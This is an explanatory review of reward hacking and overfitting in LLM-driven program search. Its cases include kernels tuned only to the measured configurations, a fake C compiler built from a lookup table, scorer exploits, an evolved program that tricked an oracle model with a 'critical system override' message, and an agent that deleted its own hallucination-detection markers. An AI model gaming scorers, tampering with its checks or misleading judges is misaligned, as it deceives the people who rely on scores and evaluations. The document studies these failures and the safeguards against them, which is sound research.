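| Cause | Wins | Example | Measured | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured configurations | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong answers from code the search never ran | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini | 36.5× | Wrong |
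| Method suited only to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room to improve on the hidden configuration | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus | 1.26× | 1.00× |
| Hidden configuration revealed in the specification | 4 | Keccak hash, Gemini | 10.4× | 15.7× |

### Fast on the benchmark and slow elsewhere

Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs. The kernel takes several tables of numbers, multiplies matching entries together and adds up the products. All three measured configurations had two tables, while the hidden one had three tables and a different kind of arithmetic. In its fourth round, Opus added a branch for exactly two tables, with three multiplications written out instead of a loop. Opus called this "the benchmark case" in its explanation. A general loop handled any other number of tables, and the model had no reason to speed it up. The resulting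 kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 0.90 times as fast on the hidden one.

GPT-5.5 did the same with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Its kernel used fast code for the measured sizes and a much slower general method for all others. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the measured sizes but 0.23 times as fast on the hidden size.

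A kernel can overfit in this way without a special branch. One task was a type of multiplication used in cryptography that the chip has no built-in instruction for. Opus rewrote a small routine so that each copy builds a table of 16 values and looks up answers in it. A thread contains 3 copies of this routine in the measured configurations and 15 in the hidden one, where the products are twice as long. Fifteen copies need more registers (the processor's fastest storage) than a thread has, so some data moves to slower memory. The kernel was 2.10 times as fast as the original in the measured configurations and 0.34 times as fast in the hidden one.

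Searching the code for suspicious `if` statements would not have revealed this. The hidden mode never came up in Opus's ten rounds of explanations, so Opus probably didn't neglect it deliberately. It improved what the score measured, and nothing in the feedback showed what got worse elsewhere.

Whether such a kernel is worse than the original depends on the user's workload, as it does for the version of Bowtie2 that Langdon and Harman evolved for one kind of DNA data. Suppose a workload contains only cases like the measured ones and cases like the hidden one. The new sumcheck kernel saves time overall unless the original kernel spent more than about 89% of its time on cases like the hidden one. For the multiplication kernel, the limit is about 21%. Many users would accept the first kernel, but far fewer could safely accept the second without checking their workload.

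### Wrong code that never ran

A search can't correct errors in code it never runs. In one cryptographic task, the kernel checked lookups in a table and had to support two kinds of arithmetic, but the measured configurations used only one. Gemini wrote code for both, and a constant in the code for the unmeasured kind was off by 5 out of about 9 billion. The kernel ran 36.5 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but gave wrong answers on the hidden configuration.

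GPT-5.5 also wrote code for both kinds of arithmetic and got the constant right. Its kernel was 46 times as fast on the measured configurations and 27 times as fast on the hidden one. Neither this constant nor the wrong one affected any score, so the correctness of the unused code depended entirely on the model, not on selection.

The other kernel that gave wrong answers draws random samples from a distribution with many dimensions. Opus wrote separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, which were the values measured, and sent every other case to the 32-dimension version. The hidden configuration had 24 dimensions, so the kernel treated it as if it had 32. This failure is more like that of candidate F, the sorting function that lost repeated prices.

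### Methods that depend on the test data

In another task, the kernel had to add many points into buckets, and random numbers determined which bucket each point went to. The measured data spread the points evenly, but in the hidden data one bucket received about 38% of them. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to a single thread, which was efficient when the buckets were about equally full. On the hidden data, one thread had to do more than a third of the work, and the speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02.

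Opus used a different method that also relied on evenly filled buckets, and its speed-up fell from 8.36 to 1.18 on the hidden configuration. Under Gallego's 5% threshold, this still counts as a successful transfer, although most of the gain disappeared. "Transferred" can therefore mean anything from a small remaining gain to a better result on the hidden configuration than on the measured ones.

In a task that simulated magnetism on grids of three measured sizes, Opus's final kernel was about 4% slower than the original on the two larger grids. The loop still kept it because its geometric mean speedup across all three was 1.13, so it must have been about 57% faster on the smallest grid. It was 6% slower on the hidden grid, which was between the two larger sizes.

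### When the specification gives away the hidden case

Three of the cryptographic specifications mistakenly mentioned the hidden configuration. One revealed that the hidden test of the Keccak hash would use a variant called SHAKE128. Gemini wrote a fast branch for that variant, and its kernel passed with a 15.7-fold speed-up. Gallego identified four such kernels among the 37 wins that transferred. The other 33, or 62% of all 53 wins, transferred without help from the leak.

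To test the effect of the leak, he reran the three tasks with each model, once with the original specification and once with the hidden configuration removed from it. Four of the nine final kernels had special code for the hidden configuration when the specification leaked it, compared with one when it didn't. GPT-5.5 wrote that one, and had made it fast for a range of standard sizes, including the hidden one.

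This is good evidence that the leak caused the special code, but much weaker evidence that it raised hidden scores. Seven of the nine kernels passed with the leak and eight passed without it. On the task Gallego emphasises, GPT-5.5's hidden result fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when he removed the leak, but Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29 and Gemini rose from 0.54 to 2.17. Each figure comes from a single run, so all three changes could be mostly luck.

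### How much does the 30% failure rate mean?

Two of the 16 failures were harmless. In one of them, Opus's wave simulation, the original kernel already ran at 97% of the chip's ceiling on the hidden size, so no kernel could have been much faster there. The other 14 are 26% of the 53 wins. If the four leaked cases also count as overfitting, the total rises to 18, or 34%.

Some of the small slowdowns may be timing noise. In three runs of the scientific tasks, the final kernel was no faster than the original on the measured sizes but scored 0.82 to 0.90 on the hidden one, even though the two kernels may have performed almost identically. A hidden result of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is slower than the original, but fair evidence that a 13% gain didn't carry over. Timing was much more consistent on most of the cryptographic tasks that Gallego checked, and the drops to 0.34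 and 0.23 are far too large to be noise.

Classifying the causes also took some judgment. A language model, Claude Fable 5, classified the failures under written rules, and Gallego reviewed its decisions. A second model classified 21 cases without access to the first set of labels. Its labels matched the first set in 15 cases, or in 18 when the only question was whether a case was harmless. The second model labeled two of Opus's small slowdowns, including the one on the magnetism task, as noise.

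All the runs used one type of chip, and each model attempted each task once. With 53 wins, the 95% confidence interval around a rate of 30% is roughly 20% to 44%, even if the runs are treated as independent. Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs. The sumcheck kernel was again faster on the measured configurations (5.3 times as fast) and slower on the hidden one (0.89 times as fast), but this time it had no branch for two tables. Instead, Opus had sped up only one of the two kinds of arithmetic. The multiplication win did not recur, because all ten new kernels were slower than the original. A third kernel transferred again, as it had in the first run.

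Gallego concludes that "selection pressure alone produces the gaming", but his experiment can't separate the effect of selection from that of the prompt. The models knew the scoring rule and saw results for the measured configurations, so they might have written special code for those configurations even in a single attempt. Comparing the evolved programs with programs written from the same information, but without the evolutionary loop, would help settle this.

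Kernels with high measured scores often did well on the hidden configurations too. On the sumcheck, multiplication, lookup and sampling tasks, another model's kernel scored higher than the failed ones on the measured configurations and still performed well on the hidden one. GPT-5.5's sumcheck kernel was 10.1 times as fast on the measured configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the hidden one. On other tasks, including the Fourier transform, the highest-scoring kernel failed. The measured score was therefore some guide to quality, but Gallego couldn't use it to decide which of the best kernels to trust.

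### Longer searches and higher failure rates

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, reports much higher rates. The search's own score improved but the more realistic measure did not in 73.8% of its GPU-kernel optimisations and 46.8% of its contest-program optimisations. The tasks came from two public benchmarks, KernelBench for the kernels and ALE-Bench for the contest problems. The paper calls all such cases reward hacking, whether or not a model tried to cheat.

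*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later work on larger programs, reprints the four-author paper in full. The researchers tested three models on 43 kernel tasks and 10 contest problems, with three runs of each combination and 100 steps per run. They used a tree search, which can return to earlier programs and branch from them. During a run, they scored each kernel on its speed in isolation. Afterwards, they put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast that model trained.

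This second measurement explains much of the difference from Gallego's 30%. If a kernel accounts for only 2% of the training time (an invented figure), doubling its speed makes training about 1% faster, and timing noise can hide that gain. The researchers would then record a case of reward hacking, even though the kernel is twice as fast. Other kernels may fail in training because of real defects, such as not computing the gradients (the quantities a model needs to learn). The rate includes both kinds of case because the researchers classified each run from its two scores alone, whereas Gallego tried to diagnose each case.

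The thresholds also differ. Zhao and colleagues counted any measured speed-up above 1.0 as a gain, while Gallego required 1.05. Over 100 steps, a lucky timing can easily produce a result slightly above 1.0. But Zhao and colleagues also accepted any real speed-up above 1.0, which is easier to reach than the 1.05 Gallego required on the hidden configuration. Under their rule, only 12 or 13 of Gallego's 53 wins would have failed, instead of 16. Gallego's rate is also a share of wins, while theirs is a share of all optimisations. His 16 failures are 25% of the 65 runs that finished, so using the same denominator makes the difference between the two rates larger.

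The other likely reason is the length of the search. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap between the share of kernel tasks that improved on the search's score and the share that improved on the realistic measure grew from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. (The abstract calls these figures rates of reward hacking, but they differ slightly, because a run that improved only on the realistic measure would narrow the gap.) Gallego's searches mostly stopped after 10 to 15 rounds, and his rate is close to their figure at 10 steps. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies measured different things.

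Some of this growth would happen even if the programs never got worse. The best score found so far can only rise, so the share of tasks with an apparent gain can only rise too, even if real performance does not. The result therefore shows that the search's score became less informative as the runs went on, but not that later programs were worse than earlier ones.

### Contest programs on private tests

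Contest programs give a cleaner test because the private cases measure the same task as the public ones. ALE-Bench takes its problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. In each, a program must find the best solution it can to something like a packing or scheduling problem, where finding the ideal answer is infeasible. In the ICLR study, the search used a limited set of public cases, and the final score came from the full private set. A program that improved only on the public cases had probably adapted to them or been lucky.

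Without any self-critique step, the rate was 44.1% on these problems, compared with 78.5% on kernels. The lower rate is consistent with the closer match between the two measurements, but it is rather uncertain because there were only ten problems and results for individual models ranged from 33% to 56%.

Pelleriti and colleagues made a similar check on 30 run-problem pairs from their EvoTrace runs. They took each program that had set a new best public score and rescored it on AtCoder's private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, but that could be as few as two or three problems each, since there were only about seven or eight pairs per system on average.

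On one problem, ahc024, both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve raised their public scores during the search, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. Judged by public scores alone, both searches would have seemed successful. A single problem can't show which system overfits more, but the researchers only had to rerun the saved programs on the private tests to find the difference.

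### Features that work separately but not together

With whole applications, the missing cases are often combinations of features. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure this. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). A coding agent gets a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features. The specification states that people will use the software this way, and a reference program for each task passes every test.

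One task is to write a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database query language. The visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. In one case, the agent wrote separate code for each operation and passed all of these tests. But the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, so a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped them by department failed. The program passed only 35% of the hidden tests. This task has just 11 hidden tests, so each one changes the score by about 9 percentage points.

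Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models generally did worse. The gap between visible and hidden scores also tended to grow with the size of the software. Zhao and colleagues found that the minimum gap among the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). Larger programs have many more ways for features to interact, but short and long tasks had about the same number of visible tests.

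The most extreme failure was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Selection made the failure worse by favoring the lookup table over this compiler, because the table scored higher on the visible tests. However, Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate tricks of this kind, and far more programs whose features didn't work together.

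The SpecBench gap was large even without selection by visible score, so selection can't explain most of it. One of the three search methods prompts the agent to keep improving its program and returns the last version. Another returns the version with the best visible score. If selection were the main cause, this second method should have a consistently larger gap, and it doesn't. With Claude Code, all three methods had gaps of 43 to 48 points. With Codex, keeping the best-scoring version gave the largest gap, but with OpenCode it did not. In all these runs, the agents could see the results of the visible tests and write code to suit them.

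Some of the gap also comes from difficulty. Combining features is harder than implementing each one, so an unfinished program will do worse on the harder tests even if it doesn't exploit the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had evidently been able to do better but had lacked the feedback. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. They suggest that those combinations were hard to implement.

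SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using the benchmark. The compiler's 186,000 lines of code had passed a suite of more than 900 test programs written for another compiler. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of its roughly 50 failures involved invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject these, but this one accepted them because the suite used during development contained only valid programs. The 83.3% score may be too high, since half of the hidden tests came from that same suite.

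## How do evolved programs exploit faults in the scorer?

A scorer exploit is a program that gets a high score through a fault in the scorer, without doing the task. In one of the searches that Oved and colleagues analysed, the winning program scored about five times the baseline by scheduling only three of the 300 database transactions it was supposed to put into an efficient order. Most of Gallego's overfitted kernels at least handled the measured cases quickly and correctly, but this program failed on the very case that the scorer ran.

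### Three transactions out of 300

The score for this task is throughput, the amount of work the database completes in a given time. The scorer did not check that a schedule contained every transaction, and a schedule of three transactions presumably finishes much sooner than one of 300. The exploit scored 21,277, while the best programs that scheduled every transaction scored about 4,400.

Oved and colleagues caught the exploit by rerunning programs and counting the transactions. They went through each run in order and reran a program only if it would have set a new record, so they needed about six reruns per run instead of 200. In 3 of the 120 runs, the best program was an exploit.

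Three runs were enough to distort the comparison, because researchers report the best program from many runs. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling before the check and 1.02 times after it. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit, the best program from 40 runs has a 64% chance of being an exploit.

Many runs never triggered the fault. All 40 of EvoX's winning programs scheduled every transaction, as did all 118 that Oved and colleagues checked after switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing the scorer only on those programs would not have revealed the fault.

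### How an exploit takes over a population

In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the candidates got the score it produced. Each candidate took about 33,000 tokens, so the run used over two million tokens on variants of a program that didn't work.

The exploit spreads through the ordinary rules of the loop. A program with a record score becomes a parent more often, and its children inherit the omission unless an edit restores the missing transactions. A child that restores them scores about 4,400 at best, down from 21,277, so the search selects against the repair, just as the shop's search would have discarded a repaired candidate F. High-scoring programs also appear in prompts as examples, so the model can copy the exploit into lineages that didn't inherit it. Separate islands would delay this only until they next exchanged their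 best programs.

Correcting the scorer afterwards may not rescue such a run. Oved and colleagues tried to score each run by its best program that scheduled all the transactions, but they had to drop three runs because exploits had filled the entire upper part of the archive.

### A program that set its own prices

In the Cloudcast task, a program plans a cheap way to send data through a network to several destinations. The scorer simulated the plan and added up the transfer charges, but it read the price of each link from the submitted plan instead of the network description given to the program. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and appear to cost a fraction of its true price.

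False prices are harder to catch than missing transactions. Counting deliveries doesn't expose them, because all the data arrives, and running the program again reproduces the same false price. To find them, Oved and colleagues had to compare the links in each plan with the original network. Among the winning programs from 113 runs, they found two whose reported price was false. One was EvoX's best Cloudcast program, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over sampling from 8% to 5%. An inflated lead of 8% also looks much less suspicious than a fivefold one.

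The table lists what each scorer accepted and how often the best program of a run took advantage of it.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected | Effect on evolution's best score relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | Fell from 5.06 to 1.02 once removed |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | False prices | 2 of 113 | Fell from 1.08 to 1.05 once removed |
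| PRISM | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | None, because a check had excluded them |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

The most frequent exploit did no harm. PRISM's logs recorded the share of requests each program answered, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the bad programs without rerunning anything. The scorers for the two geometric tasks check the program's output directly.

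### Polygons, integrals and sofas

Direct checks are also possible for most mathematical constructions, but the checks can have faults. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments, which often arose because computers round numbers and can examine a curve or a movement at only finitely many points. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, writes in a blog post about the project, *math discovery at scale* (2025), that designing scorers AlphaEvolve couldn't exploit took non-trivial human effort. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists designing such scorers first among the jobs that remain for the mathematician.

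Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve looked for a counterexample. The first scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other corner equal to within that precision.

To repair the scorer, the researchers rescaled all polygons to the same diameter and divided the error, a measure of how unequal the four distances were, by the square of the shortest side. Shrinking a cluster of corners to half its size roughly halves the differences between the distances but also cuts the divisor to a quarter, so the scaled error doubles. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew existed, but none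 in which every corner has four.

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The scorer had to estimate integrals (areas under curves) numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one whose score the estimate inflated. These scores were impossibly high, since a theorem rules out anything above 0.411. The team didn't repeat the experiment, but say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, as they did for related problems. A computer can integrate such functions without estimating their values between sample points.

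The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that fits round a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions. If the scorer had checked only those positions, a sofa could have passed through a wall while moving from one to the next. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the largest possible sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates.

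The sofa scorer's errors lower a candidate's score rather than raise it. It gives the new shape a volume of 1.81, while the researchers estimate the true volume at 1.84, so the score is slightly low but not inflated by a gap in the checking.

Exact arithmetic also prevents exploits based on rounding, but it can restrict the search. In a problem about how many points can lie on a set of lines, the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts, which excludes some possible arrangements. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve instead evolved an optimisation program that used ordinary rounded numbers and took about five hours per run on one GPU. The researchers then converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything, rounding in the cautious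 direction wherever they still had to round. This protects the published result, but a search can still waste time on candidates that look good only because of rounding.

### Scorers that contain a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which the scorer used a language model. In the first, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay to see the function's value at a point, or pay more to question an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model.

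AlphaEvolve found a way of phrasing a question that sometimes made the oracle state the function in its reply. After that, the best programs were the ones that tricked the oracle fastest. The researchers repaired the scorer by restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". This worked better, but the oracle, a cheap model, often answered difficult questions incorrectly, so the program had to work with unreliable information.

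The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards: one who always tells the truth, one who always lies, and one who is truthful only about a particular door. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy worth $110 per game, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Later versions reworded the questions, and one earned $93.

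The last version in the paper earned the full $110, as several readers commented under Tao's post. It told the guard that a "critical system override" had suspended its personality and that it now had to tell the truth. The earlier rewording is harder to judge, because asking a confused guard a question more clearly seems within the rules. Selection did not distinguish between the two changes, since both raised the average winnings.

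### The AI CUDA Engineer

A well-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search that uses an LLM to write GPU kernels, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning. People who tried the published kernels soon disputed this. One kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original.

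The scorer checked whether each kernel gave the right answer, but a kernel could pass without doing the calculation by reusing memory that still held the reference program's correct result. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code and said it would strengthen the scorer and revise its paper. Outsiders could find the fault because the company had published the kernels.

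More recent figures come from public kernel-writing competitions, where people and coding agents can submit entries and anyone can read the scoring code. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, report exploits ranging from manipulated timers to physically impossible speeds. In three competitions, 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) were hacks. After the organisers added a detection system, the share fell to 0.37% (152 of 40,998). Both figures exclude exploits that nobody recognised, so the true rates may be higher.

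### Judging patches to real software

The GSO (General Software Optimization) benchmark tests whether models can speed up real codebases, such as the numerical library NumPy. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. GSO's developers noticed that some patches met these conditions by gaming the benchmark, so they built a detector based on a language model.

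For each patch, the detector gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric for distinguishing improvement from gaming. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, and the detector uses the majority verdict. The developers tuned the rubric by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand. This tuning should reduce false alarms, but it can't show how many hacks the detector missed.

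On average, the detector classed about 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of attempts were hacks that passed, and for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 that figure was as high as 30%. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that also gained enough speed to meet the 95% threshold, but these were enough to drop o3 from second to sixth place when the developers adjusted the ranking.

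In one case, o3 exploited the scorer in the strict sense, by making the benchmark time a different copy of NumPy from the one o3 was supposed to improve. Other hacks relied on missing tests, as GenProg's deletions did. A Gemini model sped up the Pydantic library by deleting code that users need to save certain objects to a file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but checked only the first, middle and last entries. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, so the program returns row 3 where the user asked for row 7.

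At least one verdict that a program was a hack is debatable. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answer for each of the 65,536 possible values in a table. Unlike the table in the fake C compiler, this one covers every input of its type. The developers objected that the patch helped only the case that some tests used and bypassed other normal behaviour of the function. They also acknowledged that what counts as a hack can be surprisingly unclear.

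The models date from 2025 and worked on each task without an evolutionary loop. The GSO figures therefore suggest how often such models write exploits before any selection. A search that kept the fastest patch to pass the tests could then favour those exploits over legitimate patches.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove that a change to a practical coding agent will help, so Zhang and colleagues use benchmark scores as evidence instead. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the Darwin Gödel Machine in a line of similar systems that includes the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

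In each round, a parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature for itself. It then adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes the child. The scorer first gives the child ten programming tasks. Agents that can still edit code get 50 more, and the strongest get 200 in total. One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the original agent. It had gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, even though that benchmark includes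 the 50 search tasks.

Most of the remaining improvement seems real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, almost matching the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%, and that gain could be partly luck.

SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark because people had checked that every task was solvable. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent gets no credit for a correct repair on these tasks, so selection may favour agents that guess what the tests expect.

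In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, in which language models make things up. The agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool they had never run. The scorer detected these false claims using special markers in an agent's output. One agent removed the markers from its own code and received a high score because the scorer could no longer detect the fault. Another agent improved its score to 1.67 without tampering.

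Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behaviour in their agents. An agent can remove the markers without malice, because selection rewards hiding a fault from the scorer as readily as correcting it. Tampering was more frequent when the agents could see the checks, but the underlying weakness remained when the checks were hidden, because the scorer still depended on code the agents could edit.

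## Which safeguards keep the score tied to the goal?

People discovered most of the failures described so far by running the winning program on a case the search had not used. This kind of held-out test can be small. Gallego, for example, used one extra configuration per task. But the test can reveal a fault only if the fault affects the held-out case, so the choice of case matters a lot.

### What to hide

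Gallego draws six design rules from his kernel experiments. One is to check whether the task description reveals the hidden case, as three of his specifications did. Removing those leaks stopped the models from copying special code for the hidden cases. On the Keccak task, the new kernels still ran 10 to 16 times as fast as the original on the hidden variant, so the copied code had helped little there.

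Removing a leak doesn't help if the model can guess the hidden case. In one hash task, GPT-5.5 wrote fast code for the hidden 32-byte width even without the leak. The guess did no harm there, and the model probably made it because a well-known signature scheme uses that width.

The danger is greatest when the hidden case comes from a short public list. The Kyber task does arithmetic with remainders after division by a fixed number, and published cryptographic standards use only a handful of such numbers, including 3329, 8380417 and 12289. A kernel with a fast branch for each of them would pass a hidden test on any of them but could still be slow for every other number. The experimenter could instead hide an input size, drawn at random so that no single size has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked. Ten branches, each written for one size, would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance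 of covering the hidden size.

Gallego also recommends avoiding round numbers. In two of his simulation tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote fast code for grid widths that were powers of two. The hidden widths, 192 and 1,536, are not powers of two, so the slower general code ran and the gains vanished.

A program that can't guess the exact size can still treat whole ranges of sizes differently. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, Gallego found that an attack based on ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one based on individual values. The hidden cases that exposed the subtlest failures he found changed the distribution of the data or the work done by each thread, not the size.

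### Testing speed as well as correctness

A hidden test that checks only for correct answers would have missed most of Gallego's failures. Of the 16 kernels whose gains didn't carry over, 14 gave correct answers on the hidden configuration. Someone who wants a faster program therefore has to compare its speed with the original's on the hidden configuration.

Timings are noisy, and a single hidden configuration gives only one comparison. Gallego's timings varied by less than 1% between repeats on three of the four tasks he checked, but by about 10% on the fourth. On a task like that, a kernel that looks 5% slower on the hidden case may not be slower. He also asks researchers to report the cause of each failure, so that readers can tell harmless failures from overfitting.

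### Why a held-out test wears out

A held-out test works because its results play no part in choosing the program. Suppose a team keeps rewriting the prompt and rerunning the search until the held-out score is good. The model never saw the held-out cases, but the team used them to select the program, so the held-out score now overstates the program's quality for the same reasons as the original fitness score.

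By Gallego's worst-case formula, a team checking one finished program needs about 150 randomly drawn hidden cases to be 95% sure that its score isn't too high by more than a tenth of the range. The team needs about 530 cases if ten yes-or-no results have already influenced the choice of program.

A team that wants to learn from hidden test results needs a second hidden set for the final check, or new cases each time. New cases take almost no effort if a program can generate them at random, but a lot of work if a person has to write them. Showing agents a good test can still be worthwhile. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the SQL database improved a great deal, but the improvement had to be measured on other tests.

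### A model as the inspector

A language model can check a program by reading its code instead of running it on more cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared the two methods in *EVILGENIE*. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests. The model judge saw the problem statement and the finished program, and classed the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack, or a "heuristic" that works only for some inputs. For example, one heuristic solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all large ones.

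When used as a judge, GPT-5 caught every known hack on the 145 clearly stated problems and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added very little. Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, 7 were hacks, 3 were heuristics, and 4 were honest attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every hidden test.

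This evidence for model judges is weaker than it sounds. The published rates imply that the programs used to compare judges contained only about four hacks on clearly stated problems, and that the best judges found all of them. Nobody read most of the programs that no detector flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would have counted as legitimate. Gabor and colleagues also expect judging to be harder on larger codebases, and they cite other researchers who had less success with model judges.

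Gallego's results seem to suggest the opposite. He recommends a simple text search for branches that test configuration values, which would have flagged every kernel that cheated this way. But he thinks some failures can't be found by reading the code, such as those of the multiplication kernel that ran short of registers and the lookup kernel with one slightly wrong constant.

Both findings can be true because the programs failed in different ways. A competent reader can see from a page of code that a contest program doesn't solve the stated problem if it stores test answers or prints 0 for large inputs. Gallego's multiplication kernel solved the problem by a sensible method, but it was slow because of how the compiler and the chip handled it.

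The two studies also used different kinds of hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same suite as the visible tests, so a heuristic that worked on the visible tests had a good chance of working on the hidden ones. Gallego deliberately hid a different kind of case from the visible ones. A judge and a held-out test are therefore worth combining, particularly when the hidden cases resemble the visible ones.

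A judge needs at least one model call per program. If its verdict counts towards fitness, the search favours programs the judge rates favourably, including those that mislead it. Programs in the AlphaEvolve puzzle game earned more by sending a model the message that its personality had been suspended, and a code comment could mislead a judge in a similar way. Using the judge only after the search avoids selecting for such comments.

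### Checks built into the scorer

Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve documentation includes a page on these problems, *Reward hacking prevention*. The page gives advice but no measurements of how well its checks work. The table pairs the page's main checks with failures of the kinds described earlier.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the code outside the marked region with the original | A candidate that edits its surroundings, such as a timer | An exploit written inside the marked region |
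| Reject code that uses functions for reaching the operating system or inspecting other code | A program that deletes the answer files | A schedule that leaves out transactions |
| Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | A random answer that happened to score well | A wrong answer that is the same every time |
| Flag a program that finishes in microseconds | Stored answers | Candidate F, which took 2 milliseconds when the correct version took 3 |
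| Keep the scoring code in a file the model can't see | Code written to suit a particular check | Faults that a search finds by trial and error |

Most of these checks take little compute. Running a program twice doubles the compute needed to score it, but a search could do this only for candidates about to become the new best. The time check also needs some judgment, since a fast program may be a real improvement.

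Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which give every candidate the same test inputs. This makes comparisons fairer, but candidates can adapt to those particular inputs, which may be why Google Cloud recommends validating the winner on held-out data.

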